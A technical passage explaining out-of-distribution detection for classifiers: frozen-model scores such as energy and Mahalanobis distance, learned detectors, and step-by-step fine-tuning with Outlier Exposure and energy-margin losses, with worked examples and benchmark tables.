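For text classifiers, Jelenić and colleagues measure how sharply each layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. Their score is the sum of the squared partial derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input, which they estimate from 50 pairs of random vectors. The score tends to be lower for in-distribution texts. The method outperformed others that need no training data, but it detected changes of background better than new classes, which limits its use for developers who mainly want to detect new classes.

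A team with no in-distribution inputs at release could at first only record scores, then set the threshold once enough ordinary inputs have arrived.

### Large models with undisclosed training data

Developers often can't find out what data a large pretrained model was trained on. Jelenić and colleagues note that models from the widely used Hugging Face library often come without comprehensive details of their training. This makes it unclear which inputs count as unlike the training data. For example, a car is out-of-distribution for a leaf classifier, even if the pretrained model it was built from may have been trained on millions of images of cars.

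*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, 2024), a survey, sorts methods by whether the user may modify or retrain the model, and puts large pretrained models in a separate category. In practice, the developer of such a model has to define ID by the task. If a company has fine-tuned a model to sort customer emails, the emails used for fine-tuning can serve as the ID data. A request for a soup recipe is OOD for that task, but the original training text almost certainly included recipes, so a detector that looks for text unlike the model's training data may miss it.

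With a model such as CLIP, the developer can define the task by listing class names, but this works only if the model can match those names to the right images. In *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026), three CLIP-type models used this method to sort microscope images of breast tissue into three classes. They classified only 22–32% of the images correctly, which is no better than guessing.

They then defined the task with labelled images instead. Their method runs the dataset through the unchanged model once and records each class's average features and how the features vary around those averages. It then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest class average, accounting for this variation and ignoring directions that the dataset barely uses. Accuracy rose to 81–84%. The AUROC was 82–89% on near-OOD images and above 99% on far-OOD images, but near-OOD AUROC was much lower on ImageNet-1K,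 at 66–76%.

The labelled images took the place of the undisclosed training data, and the developer didn't have to change any weights. The undisclosed data may include some of the OOD test images, though, so a high AUROC shows only that the detector can separate the task's inputs from other inputs. To test how the detector responds to something the model has never encountered, a developer could photograph a product that came out after the model's release.

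## Detection that leaves the original predictions unchanged

A detector built on a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, can't make the classifier less accurate. Fine-tuning can, so it is worth the risk only if it beats the best detector the team could build without it. Beating maximum softmax probability (MSP) is weak evidence of that, because MSP ranked among the lower methods on average when *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 post-hoc methods on 56 classifiers.

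### What the energy score keeps and softmax discards

The energy score comes from a family of models that give every pairing of an input x with a class y a number, its energy E(x, y), which should be low for plausible pairings. To get the probability of a class, such a model divides exp(−E(x, y)) by the sum of the same term over all classes. Liu and colleagues point out that this is the softmax formula if E(x, y) = −f_y(x), the negative of the logit. The energy of the input alone, as defined earlier, is then minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)). For the predicted class, the earlier relation between probability and energy becomes

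log MSP = f_max(x) + E(x)

where f_max(x) is the largest logit. ID inputs tend to have a higher top logit, which raises MSP, but also a lower energy, which reduces it. The two effects partly cancel in MSP.

The photograph of a house number that got an MSP of 0.99 had a negative energy of 7.11, compared with 11.19 for the ID image that got an MSP of 1.0. By the formula, their top logits were about 7.1 and 11.2. The classifier responded much more weakly to the house number, but softmax gave both images similar MSPs because one class was far ahead of the others in each.

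Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer energy. An energy-based model assigns each input the probability density p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z is the same for all inputs, so low energy would mean that an input is common in the ID data. But ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because adding 5 to every logit of an input lowers its energy by 5 without changing its class probabilities or the training loss. The developer therefore has to measure whether energy separates ID from OOD inputs in a particular classifier.

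On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, replacing MSP with the energy score cut the share of OOD images missed at the usual threshold (FPR95 in the energy convention) from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six OOD sets. The average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on textures it fell from 88.50% to 85.22%. On CIFAR-100, the energy score still missed 73.60% of OOD images, compared with 80.41% for MSP, and on the plant-disease classifier it barely helped.

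### Distance from known features

The logits reduce everything the network has computed about an image to one number per class. Feature-distance scores look at the layer before, which often has hundreds of numbers per image. The most common one is the Mahalanobis distance, a version of which Bolluyt and Comaniciu used on the breast-tissue images. It needs the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around these averages and is shared by all classes. A new input with features z then gets the score

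D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which is its squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of normal variation. Suppose ID features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 2 units away from the average in the first direction scores (2/2)² = 1, which is unremarkable. An input 2 units away in the second direction scores (2/0.5)² = 16.

This scaling can greatly improve detection. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested OpenAI's CLIP with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. Plain Euclidean distance to the nearest class average had an AUROC of 50.0% on far-OOD images, no better than chance, while Mahalanobis distance reached 77.4%. The scaling can also make detection worse if the ID data hardly vary in some direction, because dividing by that tiny variance turns harmless noise into a large distance. Dropping such directions raised the AUROC to 82.5%.

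The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that each class forms one elliptical cloud. It stores the features of individual ID inputs and measures how far a new input is from, for example, the tenth closest. This can take much more storage than the averages and covariance, for which Bolluyt and Comaniciu needed 2–6 MB per dataset. Storing 768 features for each of ImageNet-1K's roughly 1.28 million training images would take about 3.9 GB, although a subset may be enough. A team that must soon delete its training data could compute the averages and covariance first, if the deletion terms allow it.

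Distance and energy scores tend to catch different inputs. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023) compared the energy score with a score based on Mahalanobis distances on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The distance score missed 13.1% of textures, while the energy score missed 30.7%. On CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD, the energy score missed slightly fewer, 48.4% against 52.6%. But the distance score still had the higher AUROC, so energy's advantage on these images depended on the threshold.

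### Small detectors trained on a frozen model

Both kinds of score use a fixed formula, but a developer can also train a small additional network on the frozen model's features. Lafon and colleagues' method, HEAT, starts from the energy score, a Mahalanobis-type score on the usual features, and another on how much the features vary across the image. For each score, a six-layer network learns a correction. Training needs no OOD examples. It lowers the corrected energy of real ID features and raises that of artificial ones, which HEAT generates by moving random feature vectors step by step towards lower energy. A penalty on large corrections keeps each corrected score close to the original.

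On CIFAR-10, HEAT missed 23.5% of OOD images on average, compared with 32.6% for energy and 48.2% for MSP. Each of the three corrected scores missed about 31% on its own, so most of the gain came from combining them. On ImageNet-1K, HEAT missed 34.4%, compared with 57.7% for energy, but DICE, an existing method that trains no network, was almost as good at 35.9%. HEAT still improved on the Mahalanobis-type score when trained on only a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set.

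A confidence branch is another kind of added network, which reads the classifier's features and estimates whether the classifier's answer is correct. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores, including learned confidence, on several image datasets. On a convolutional network, learned confidence was among the best scores for finding the classifier's own mistakes on ID images. For near-OOD images, the energy score and the largest logit performed best most consistently, and scores based on feature geometry did better as the OOD images became less similar to the ID images. This makes sense because a branch trained only on ID images learns which familiar images are difficult but sees no unfamiliar ones.

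Some confidence branches don't suit a finished model because they change the loss that trains the classifier. Two of the three designs in the study do this. The third, ConfidNet, keeps the ordinary loss and adds the branch to the classifier.

### How the original training affects the detector

Someone who retrofits a model has to accept how it was trained. To measure how much the training recipe matters, Krumpl and colleagues varied only the recipe across the 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet-1K, and ran the 21 detectors on eight OOD test sets.

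More accurate models tended to be better at detection only up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it, so a high accuracy barely predicts how well detection will work. Some detectors, however, became markedly worse as accuracy rose further. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this decline to techniques such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice training images. These techniques narrow the range of the top logits and compress the features, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

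The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of model and detector explained 21%, far more than the choice of model or detector alone. For example, ReAct, which clips unusually large features before computing a score, performed at about its best with the original training recipe, on which researchers usually develop such methods, but was much less reliable with others. Clipping can also change the model's class predictions unless the developer computes them from the unclipped features.

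For a model trained in the standard way, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the methods that score highest on established benchmarks. For one trained with heavy augmentation or regularisation, they recommend nearest-neighbour distance or GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many layers. GRAM's average AUROC across the 56 models was only 1.7 points below its AUROC with the original training recipe.

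In the same experiments, MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ID images with an AUROC of only 67.7%. For nearest-neighbour distance, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. Many of MSP's false alarms are therefore images that the classifier gets wrong. Those alarms count against MSP in a test of OOD detection, but they may be useful to an operator who has a person review flagged images.

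A single training setting can determine whether a detector works. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on hand-checked, difficult OOD photographs and on simple synthetic images such as noise. The best results on the photographs came from applying Mahalanobis distance to models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The best of these detectors missed fewer than 30% of the photographs, while the largest logit missed roughly 45–60%.

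Many of the same detectors failed on the noise. When the final training on ImageNet-1K used a learning rate of 0.01, Mahalanobis distance usually detected nearly all of the synthetic images. With a rate of 0.03, it always missed at least 30% of them, although the models were about equally accurate. The largest logit detected nearly all of them at both rates. A developer could use both scores and flag an input if its Mahalanobis distance is too high or its largest logit is too low. But if each score rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs, the pair could reject up to 10%, so the thresholds would need to be loosened to keep the total at 5%.

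Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict the right detector from the model alone. They measured how tightly the features of each class cluster and how well those features line up with the last layer's weights, and a simple predictor used the eight resulting measurements to pick a shortlist of detectors for each model. When they fitted the predictor on one convolutional network and applied it to another, the best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer in performance to the best available detector than the strongest single fixed choice did. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one. For most models, the developer still has to try several detectors on real data.

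### Frozen models at larger scale

The choice of detector may matter less with a large pretrained model. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two very different detectors on frozen image and language models of increasing size. The first uses Mahalanobis distance without class labels, with a single mean and covariance for all ID data. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a network of about 8 million parameters on the frozen features, which takes two minutes on one graphics card. Given a feature vector, the network estimates the direction of more probable ID features and how sharply the density curves at that point. The detector flags unusual combinations of the two.

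The table gives the AUROC of both detectors. DINOv3 is an image model and Qwen3 is a language model. The near-OOD images come from two difficult test sets for a 200-class version of ImageNet. CLINC150 measures detection of new types of user request, and SST measures detection of text from other sources.

| Frozen model | Test | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | Near-OOD images | 70.7% | 61.4% |
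| DINOv3, base | Near-OOD images | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| DINOv3, large | Near-OOD images | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | CLINC150 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | CLINC150 | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | SST | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | SST | 95.1% | 94.9% |

On the largest models, the two detectors scored within about half a point of each other, so a team with a strong enough frozen model can start with the simpler one, which needs only unlabelled ID inputs and no training. Both are fast. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds per input on the larger Qwen3 model, and it can run on the features computed while processing a prompt, before the model generates an answer.

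Barkley and colleagues compared frozen new models with fine-tuned older ones. They did not fine-tune DINOv3 or Qwen3, so these results don't show that fine-tuning is useless for large models. A fine-tuned DINOv3 might do better than the frozen one.

Size also doesn't guarantee good detection if the pretraining was of the wrong kind. On the full ImageNet-1K, Bolluyt and Comaniciu got a near-OOD AUROC of 66–76% with the same two OOD sets that Barkley and colleagues used. Their task had five times as many classes, but their three models also differed in being CLIP-type. Müller and Hein likewise found that Mahalanobis distance worked badly on models that started from CLIP, often missing more than 90% of OOD images.

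A large model can help with detection even if the deployed classifier is small. The team can keep its existing ResNet as the classifier and add a frozen DINOv3 only for detection, but it then has to run a second, possibly much larger network on every input.

### What task fine-tuning does to language models

Many text classifiers are general language models fine-tuned on labelled examples of a task. This ordinary fine-tuning has no detection objective, but it changes the features that a detector uses. Uppaal, Hu and Li measured this effect in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. In one test, the ID data were newsgroup posts sorted by topic, and the OOD data were sentence pairs from a logical inference benchmark. At the usual threshold, Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD text with the pretrained model but missed 28.5% of them after ordinary fine-tuning.

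The decline continued as training went on. With a variant that first trains the model further on the task's unlabelled text, the AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues explain this by the shape of the feature space. In the pretrained model, all newsgroup posts form one cluster, well away from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into one per topic and pushes the new clusters apart, and other kinds of text end up in the gaps.

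Fine-tuning improved detection, however, when the OOD texts came from the same source as the ID ones. Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news items into known and unknown categories. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.0% with the pretrained model, barely better than chance, and 87.7% after fine-tuning. The known and unknown items overlapped almost completely in the pretrained features, and separated once the model learned to tell the categories apart. The pretrained features mainly reflect where a text comes from and how it is written. They even separated film reviews in one collection from those in another (99.6%, against 89.3% after fine-tuning), although both collections have the same two classes, positive and negative. A team that wants to flag only new classes would count reviews flagged this way as false alarms.

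The pretrained model can't replace the classifier. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a new last layer on top of the frozen network, accuracy on the newsgroup posts was 61%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. But a team whose classifier started from a public model can usually download the original weights again and use them just for detection. The team could then use the original features to detect text from other domains and the fine-tuned features to detect new classes, though it would have to run two networks.

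More recent results from Barkley and colleagues show that newer frozen models can be good at detecting new classes too. On CLINC150, where the OOD inputs are new types of request, the frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 90.3%, compared with 82.1% for the best fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and much smaller model. On SST, where the OOD texts come from other sources, the fine-tuned BERT did better, with 98.1% against 95.1%.

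The effect of fine-tuning on detection depends on whether the training objective involves outliers, so the BERT result does not contradict the finding that fine-tuning harms the detection of foreign texts. BERT's fine-tuning included a step that trained it to distinguish ID texts from an auxiliary collection. On SST, this step alone raised the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score from 93.3% to 97.0%, while further training on ID text alone raised it only to 93.6%.

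### When a frozen model is enough

A frozen model is enough if one of its detectors misses few enough OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept. This has to hold for each kind of OOD input that matters, not just on average. The candidates should include at least the energy score, a distance score on the classifier's own features and, if the team has the resources to run it, a distance score on a large pretrained model. The test should include a few trivial inputs, such as noise and blank images, since Müller and Hein's best detectors for difficult photographs sometimes failed on such inputs.

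The team should choose the detector on one set of OOD inputs and measure it on a second set, because the best score in a comparison of several detectors usually overstates that detector's performance somewhat. A second set of 100 inputs would give only a rough estimate, as with the sample that sets the threshold. If the best frozen detector doesn't perform well enough on the second set, fine-tuning has to beat its result there.

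Frozen detectors are most likely to fail on near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, HEAT had the best average of the frozen detectors that Lafon and colleagues compared, but it missed 83.7% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the 80.0% that MSP missed. A better formula may not help if the network hasn't learned to represent the difference between known and unknown classes, as with the news categories in RoBERTa.

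Image experiments also show that further training can supply such differences. Müller and Hein applied Mahalanobis distance to the ImageNet-21k models before and after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, and fine-tuning improved detection in every case. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark in which ID and OOD test images come from the same collection, such as different models of car, so that a detector can't rely on differences in style. They found that large models performed well without further training, but that fine-tuning on the task was still the best choice in some situations.

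## Fine-tuning with outlier examples, step by step

Fine-tuning with outliers can change the network's features, so it can separate inputs whose features overlap in a frozen network. The two standard losses are Outlier Exposure (OE), which evens out the class probabilities on outliers, and the energy-margin loss, which raises the energy of outliers and lowers that of in-distribution (ID) inputs. Both use the same training loop.

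### The training loop

1. Copy the trained model, and keep the original for comparison and as a fallback.
2. Set aside some ID images and some outliers for validation.
3. Draw a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of outliers, and run both through the copy.
4. Compute the classification loss on the ID images and add the detection loss, multiplied by a weight λ.
5. Adjust the copy's weights slightly to reduce the total, then return to step 3 with new batches.
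6. After each epoch (one pass through the ID training set), measure accuracy and detection on the validation data.
7. Keep the best version and set a new threshold for it on held-out ID images.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most of their image classifiers for 10 epochs, and Liu and colleagues reused their settings for the energy-margin loss. Each batch has 128 in-distribution images and 256 outliers. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and decays towards zero on a cosine schedule. The weight λ is 0.5 for outlier exposure on images and 0.1 for the energy-margin loss.

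With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this comes to 3,910 updates and about a million outliers. Liu and colleagues report that each epoch takes 34 seconds on one graphics card and the whole run takes about six minutes.

These settings are a starting point. For small text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used two epochs and a weight of 1.0. For a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) used 15 to 20 epochs and a different optimiser, Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0001, cut to 0.00001 at epoch 10. The weight λ also needs tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it using validation outliers that differed from the test sets, and kept it low enough to have a negligible effect on accuracy.

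The new threshold in step 7 is necessary because fine-tuning changes the scores of ID images too. Suppose 95% of ID images had an energy below −8 before fine-tuning and below −20 afterwards. With the old threshold of −8, the detector would raise almost no false alarms, but it would also accept an outlier with an energy of −15.

If the developer joins the two batches, outliers make up two-thirds of the images that batch normalisation uses to update its stored averages. Most inputs in deployment are ID, so the updated averages may fit them worse than the original ones did. The developer can avoid this by freezing the averages at their original values.

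An outlier loss that falls to its minimum almost at once is a bad sign. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this could happen when they resized the outliers and the ID images with different methods. The network learned to recognise the resizing, and detection did not carry over to new OOD test sets.

### The Outlier Exposure loss

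For a classifier with K classes, OE minimises

L = mean over ID pairs (x, y) of [−log p(y | x)] + λ · mean over outliers x′ of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x′)]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where x is an ID image, y is its correct class, and p(y | x) is the softmax probability the model gives that class. The outlier term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the model's probabilities, where x′ is an outlier and the sum runs over all K classes. It reaches its minimum, log K, when every class gets a probability of 1/K.

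Because log p(k | x′) equals the logit f_k(x′) plus the energy E(x′), the outlier term for one image simplifies to

−E(x′) − (average logit)

Suppose a three-class classifier gives an outlier the logits (5, 1, 0). The exponentials of the logits add up to 152.1, so the MSP is 148.4/152.1 = 0.976 and the energy is −log 152.1 = −5.025. The average logit is 2, so the OE loss is 5.025 − 2 = 3.025. The minimum for three classes is log 3, or 1.099, so fine-tuning can lower the loss on this outlier considerably.

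If some classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target instead of a uniform distribution, although the uniform target worked well enough on their data. They also applied OE to a confidence branch, which cut the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 66.9% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

### The energy-margin loss

Liu and colleagues keep the same classification loss but replace the outlier term with two penalties on the energy:

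L = mean over ID pairs (x, y) of [−log p(y | x)] + λ · { mean over ID inputs x of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + mean over outliers x′ of [max(0, m_out − E(x′))²] }

The developer sets the margins m_in and m_out, with m_in lower than m_out. The loss penalizes an ID image if its energy is above m_in and an outlier if its energy is below m_out. Inputs on the correct side of their margin add nothing to it. With m_out = −3, the outlier with logits (5, 1, 0) is 2.025 below the margin, so its loss is 2.025² = 4.10.

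Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between ID and outlier energies. The difference could stabilize while the energies themselves kept drifting. Training was steadier with a separate target for each energy.

Researchers have since modified the loss. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) adjusts the margin and weight when the outliers resemble some classes more often than others. *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-Tuning* (2023) adds a distillation term and gives both it and the energy term a weight of 0.1 on the standard CIFAR datasets. An outlier stops affecting training once its energy rises above its margin, so easy outliers soon stop being useful. Botschen (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, makes synthetic outliers harder by lowering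 their energy during training.

### How each loss moves the logits

The gradient of a loss shows how it would change if a logit rose slightly, and training moves the logits in the opposite direction. For one outlier, the gradients with respect to the logit of class k are

OE: p_k − 1/K

Energy margin: 2 · max(0, m_out − E) · p_k

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k.

For the outlier with logits (5, 1, 0), the OE gradients are 0.642, −0.315 and −0.327. Training therefore lowers the top logit and raises the other two. The gradients always sum to zero, so OE evens out the logits without pushing their average up or down.

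The energy gradients for the same outlier, again with m_out = −3, are 3.95, 0.07 and 0.03. All are positive, so training lowers every logit, the top one by far the most. The published weights are 0.5 for OE and 0.1 for the energy margin, which make the weighted gradients on the top logit 0.32 and 0.40. The two losses therefore have a similar effect on this outlier's top logit, even though the OE weight is five times the energy weight.

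The table shows where the logits would end up if they could move freely along these gradients. In a real network they can't, because each weight affects many inputs. The last row is a separate outlier whose logits already minimise the OE loss.

| Outlier | Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | −5.025 |
| After OE | 2, 2, 2 | 0.333 | −3.099 |
| After energy-margin training | 2.82, 0.87, −0.05 | 0.834 | −3.000 |
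| Another outlier that satisfies OE | 10, 10, 10 | 0.333 | −11.099 |

### Why the score must match the loss

The outlier with logits (10, 10, 10) has the lowest possible MSP for three classes, so an MSP detector would flag it. Its energy of −11.10 is close to the −11.19 of the ID image in the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, so an energy detector might well accept it. Training on this outlier with OE would not push its logits to change, because they are already equal.

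Using MSP after energy-margin training can also fail. After that training, the outlier that began with logits (5, 1, 0) has an energy exactly at the outlier margin, but its MSP is still 0.834. The MSP threshold of 0.62 from the first detector example would accept it as in-distribution. A developer should therefore use MSP after OE and the energy score after energy-margin training, unless validation shows that another score works better.

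Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what an ideal classifier would learn from each loss. Let q be the probability that an input came from the ID data rather than from the training outliers, and let c be the highest class probability if the input is indeed ID. The ideal scores are

OE: MSP = q · c + (1 − q)/K

Energy margin: E = m_out − q · (m_out − m_in)

After OE, MSP depends on both whether the input is ID and whether its class is clear. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that identifies the country that issued a one-euro coin. All of these coins have the same design on one side, so the ideal classifier assigns every country the same probability when shown a photograph of that side. OE trains the classifier to give the same output for poker chips used as outliers, so MSP can't distinguish the coin from the chip. The energy score can distinguish them because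 it depends only on q.

But the dependence on c can be an advantage when the training outliers differ from what users send, because q is then less informative and the classifier's uncertainty about the class provides additional evidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that combining q with this uncertainty helped when the training outliers were house numbers.

### Setting the margins

The candidate values for the two margins are evidently swapped in the main text of the energy paper. It lists −3, −5 and −7 for the ID margin, but the loss requires the ID margin to be lower than the outlier margin, and the appendix plots these same values as outlier margins. According to the appendix, Liu and colleagues got the best results with an ID margin of −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and an outlier margin of −5 for both.

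Copying the swapped values would almost disable the detection loss. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, the ID image's energy of −11.19 would be below its margin and the house number's energy of −7.11 would be above its margin, so both would have an energy loss of zero. With the values from the appendix, the loss is 139.5 for the ID image and 4.5 for the house number.

Software defaults can also be misleading. *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, from the pytorch-ood library, sets both margins to −1 and the weight to 1 by default. With these settings, the ID image above would have no energy loss, and the house number would have one of 37.3. The library also averages over the combined batch, whereas the published formula averages each group separately. With 256 outliers and 128 ID images, this doubles the influence of the outliers relative to the classification loss.

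No pair of margins suits every model, because energies depend on the number of classes and the scale of the logits. If all logits are zero, the energy is −log K, which is −1.1 for three classes and −6.9 for a thousand. An outlier margin of −3 is therefore easy to reach with three classes, but with a thousand, the logits would have to average about −3.9 or less.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend looking for margins near the mean energies that the original model gives to ID and OOD samples. The plant-disease study used medians, which are less sensitive to a few extreme values. If the median energy is −11 for ID images and −7 for validation outliers, using these values as margins means that about half of each group starts with a non-zero loss. The developer could also try wider pairs, such as −13 and −5, and keep the pair that detects validation outliers best without an unacceptable drop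 in accuracy. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) tested three candidates for each margin on four datasets with closely related classes. The best ID margins were between −13 and −17, and the best outlier margins were between −5 and −9.

Wider margins can produce larger gradients, because the gradient of a squared penalty grows with the distance between the energy and the margin. For the ID image with an energy of −11.19 and a margin of −23, the energy term has a gradient of about 2.4 on the top logit after multiplication by 0.1, while the classification loss never has a gradient larger than 1 on any logit. The energy term can therefore dominate the early updates, which is a reason to start with a small learning rate. Liu and colleagues tested ID margins down to −1,000 and found that very low margins could make training difficult and detection worse. The choice among −3, −5 and −7 for the outlier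 margin mattered much less.

### Results on standard image classifiers

The table shows the main results of Liu and colleagues, averaged over six OOD test sets. FPR95 follows the energy convention, so it counts missed OOD images. The networks are WideResNets, a common type of image classifier.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, frozen model | 51.04% | 90.90% | 80.41% | 75.53% |
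| Energy score, frozen model | 33.01% | 91.88% | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| Mahalanobis distance, frozen model | 37.08% | 93.27% | 54.04% | 84.12% |
| OE fine-tuning | 8.53% | 98.30% | 58.10% | 85.19% |
| Energy-margin fine-tuning | 3.32% | 98.92% | 47.55% | 88.46% |

At the CIFAR-10 rates, a detector would miss about 3 of the 100 OOD inputs in the earlier deployment example, instead of 33, and would still raise 495 false alarms. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

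The results on CIFAR-100 are less encouraging. On average, Mahalanobis distance on the frozen model missed fewer OOD images than OE fine-tuning did, and the differences on some test sets were even larger. Liu and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance missed 26.10% of the images in iSUN, a set of scenes, while the energy fine-tuned model missed 67.23%. On textures, the figures were 39.39% and 57.01%. Fine-tuning did far better on house numbers, where it missed 28.97% against 57.52% for Mahalanobis distance, and on scenes from Places365, where it missed 51.23% against 88.83%. A team that fine-tunes without testing the frozen baselines could therefore end up with a worse detector for some of the inputs it cares about.

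Liu and colleagues ran each fine-tuning once, with a fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much detection varies between runs. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged their main OE results over 10 runs and also found large improvements. Their version of FPR95 counts false alarms, and OE cut it from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.3% to 14.0% on Tiny ImageNet. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the false-alarm rate at 90% detection fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

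The advantage of the energy-margin loss over OE is less certain. Liu and colleagues' code repository, *energy ood* (2020), includes trained models. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) compared published OE and energy models on four OOD sets. For CIFAR-10, the energy model did better on all four. For CIFAR-100, it did much better on one, with a false positive rate of 12.6% against 40.4%, but worse on the other three, and the average rates were almost identical (59.6% for energy and 59.4% for OE).

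Bitterwolf and colleagues used a different outlier collection, OpenImages, and fine-tuned with the energy margin for 10 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the energy model missed 18.6% of OOD images on average, compared with 15.2% for OE and 53.0% for the plain classifier. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 35.9%, 35.0% and 67.6%. Their OE models appear to have been trained from scratch, which may have favoured OE. In these tests, training with outliers mattered much more than the choice between the two losses. A team that already uses MSP could reasonably start with OE, which has no margins to tune, and also try the energy margin, since each run is short.

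### Changes that the energy score cannot see

The energy score depends only on the logits, so it misses any difference between inputs that the last layer discards. For example, suppose a classifier has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features. Changing the third feature from 0 to 100 doesn't change the energy, even if that feature is near 0 for every ID image.

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) analyses this weakness in general. The directions in feature space that have no effect on the logits form the null space of the last layer. When a network has more features than classes, the null space has at least as many dimensions as there are extra features. The paper's CIFAR-10 network has 128 features and 10 classes, so an input can differ from the ID data in at least 118 independent directions without changing its energy. MSP also misses these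 differences because it too uses only the logits. Mahalanobis distance can detect them because it uses the features directly.

Some directions outside the null space also affect the logits only slightly. The last layer's smallest nonzero singular value measures the effect of the weakest of these directions. If it is 0.01, moving the features 10 units in that direction moves the logits by only 0.1 units.

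Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested two remedies on methods that synthesise their own outliers and use the energy score. The first adds a linear layer before the final layer to reduce the number of features, which shrinks the null space. The second adds a penalty that raises the smallest singular value. On CIFAR-10, reducing the features from 128 to 96 and adding the penalty cut one method's average FPR95 from 33.66% to 28.22%. Reducing the features to 10, the number of classes, raised the FPR95 to 37.61%, so removing as much of the null space as possible can discard useful information.

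Isaac-Medina and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiment is especially relevant to a finished model. Applying the penalty alone to an already trained last layer raised FPR95 from 39.33% to 65.25%, and they suggest that it disturbed the feature space the network had already formed. The same penalty lowered FPR95 to 36.50% when combined with a new layer that reduced the features to 100. They did not test energy-margin fine-tuning with real outliers, so a developer should try the standard loss first and treat these additions as optional experiments.

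### Which weights to update

Hendrycks and colleagues updated the entire network, so their results are evidence for that choice. Updating the entire network gives training the most freedom to separate outliers from ID inputs, but any prediction may change, and the developer has to store a complete second model.

Updating only the last layer takes much less compute. The developer can compute the features of all training images once and reuse them in every epoch, as long as the images don't change between epochs. But if a car and a leaf have the same features, they will get the same score whatever the last layer's weights are.

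The energy score also limits what training the last layer alone can achieve. Suppose a leaf's features lie exactly halfway between those of a car and a flower. The logits are linear in the features and the logarithm of summed exponentials is convex, so the leaf's energy will be at least the average of the other two energies, whatever weights the last layer has. The last layer therefore cannot give the leaf a lower energy than both the car and the flower. If outliers surround the ID data in feature space, the developer has to update earlier layers, which can move the features.

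A loose comparison with detectors on frozen features also suggests that deeper changes help. On CIFAR-10, HEAT, which keeps the features frozen, missed just over 25% fewer OOD images than the plain energy score, while full energy-margin fine-tuning missed about 90% fewer. HEAT used no outliers, so some of the difference must come from the extra data rather than the choice of which weights to train.

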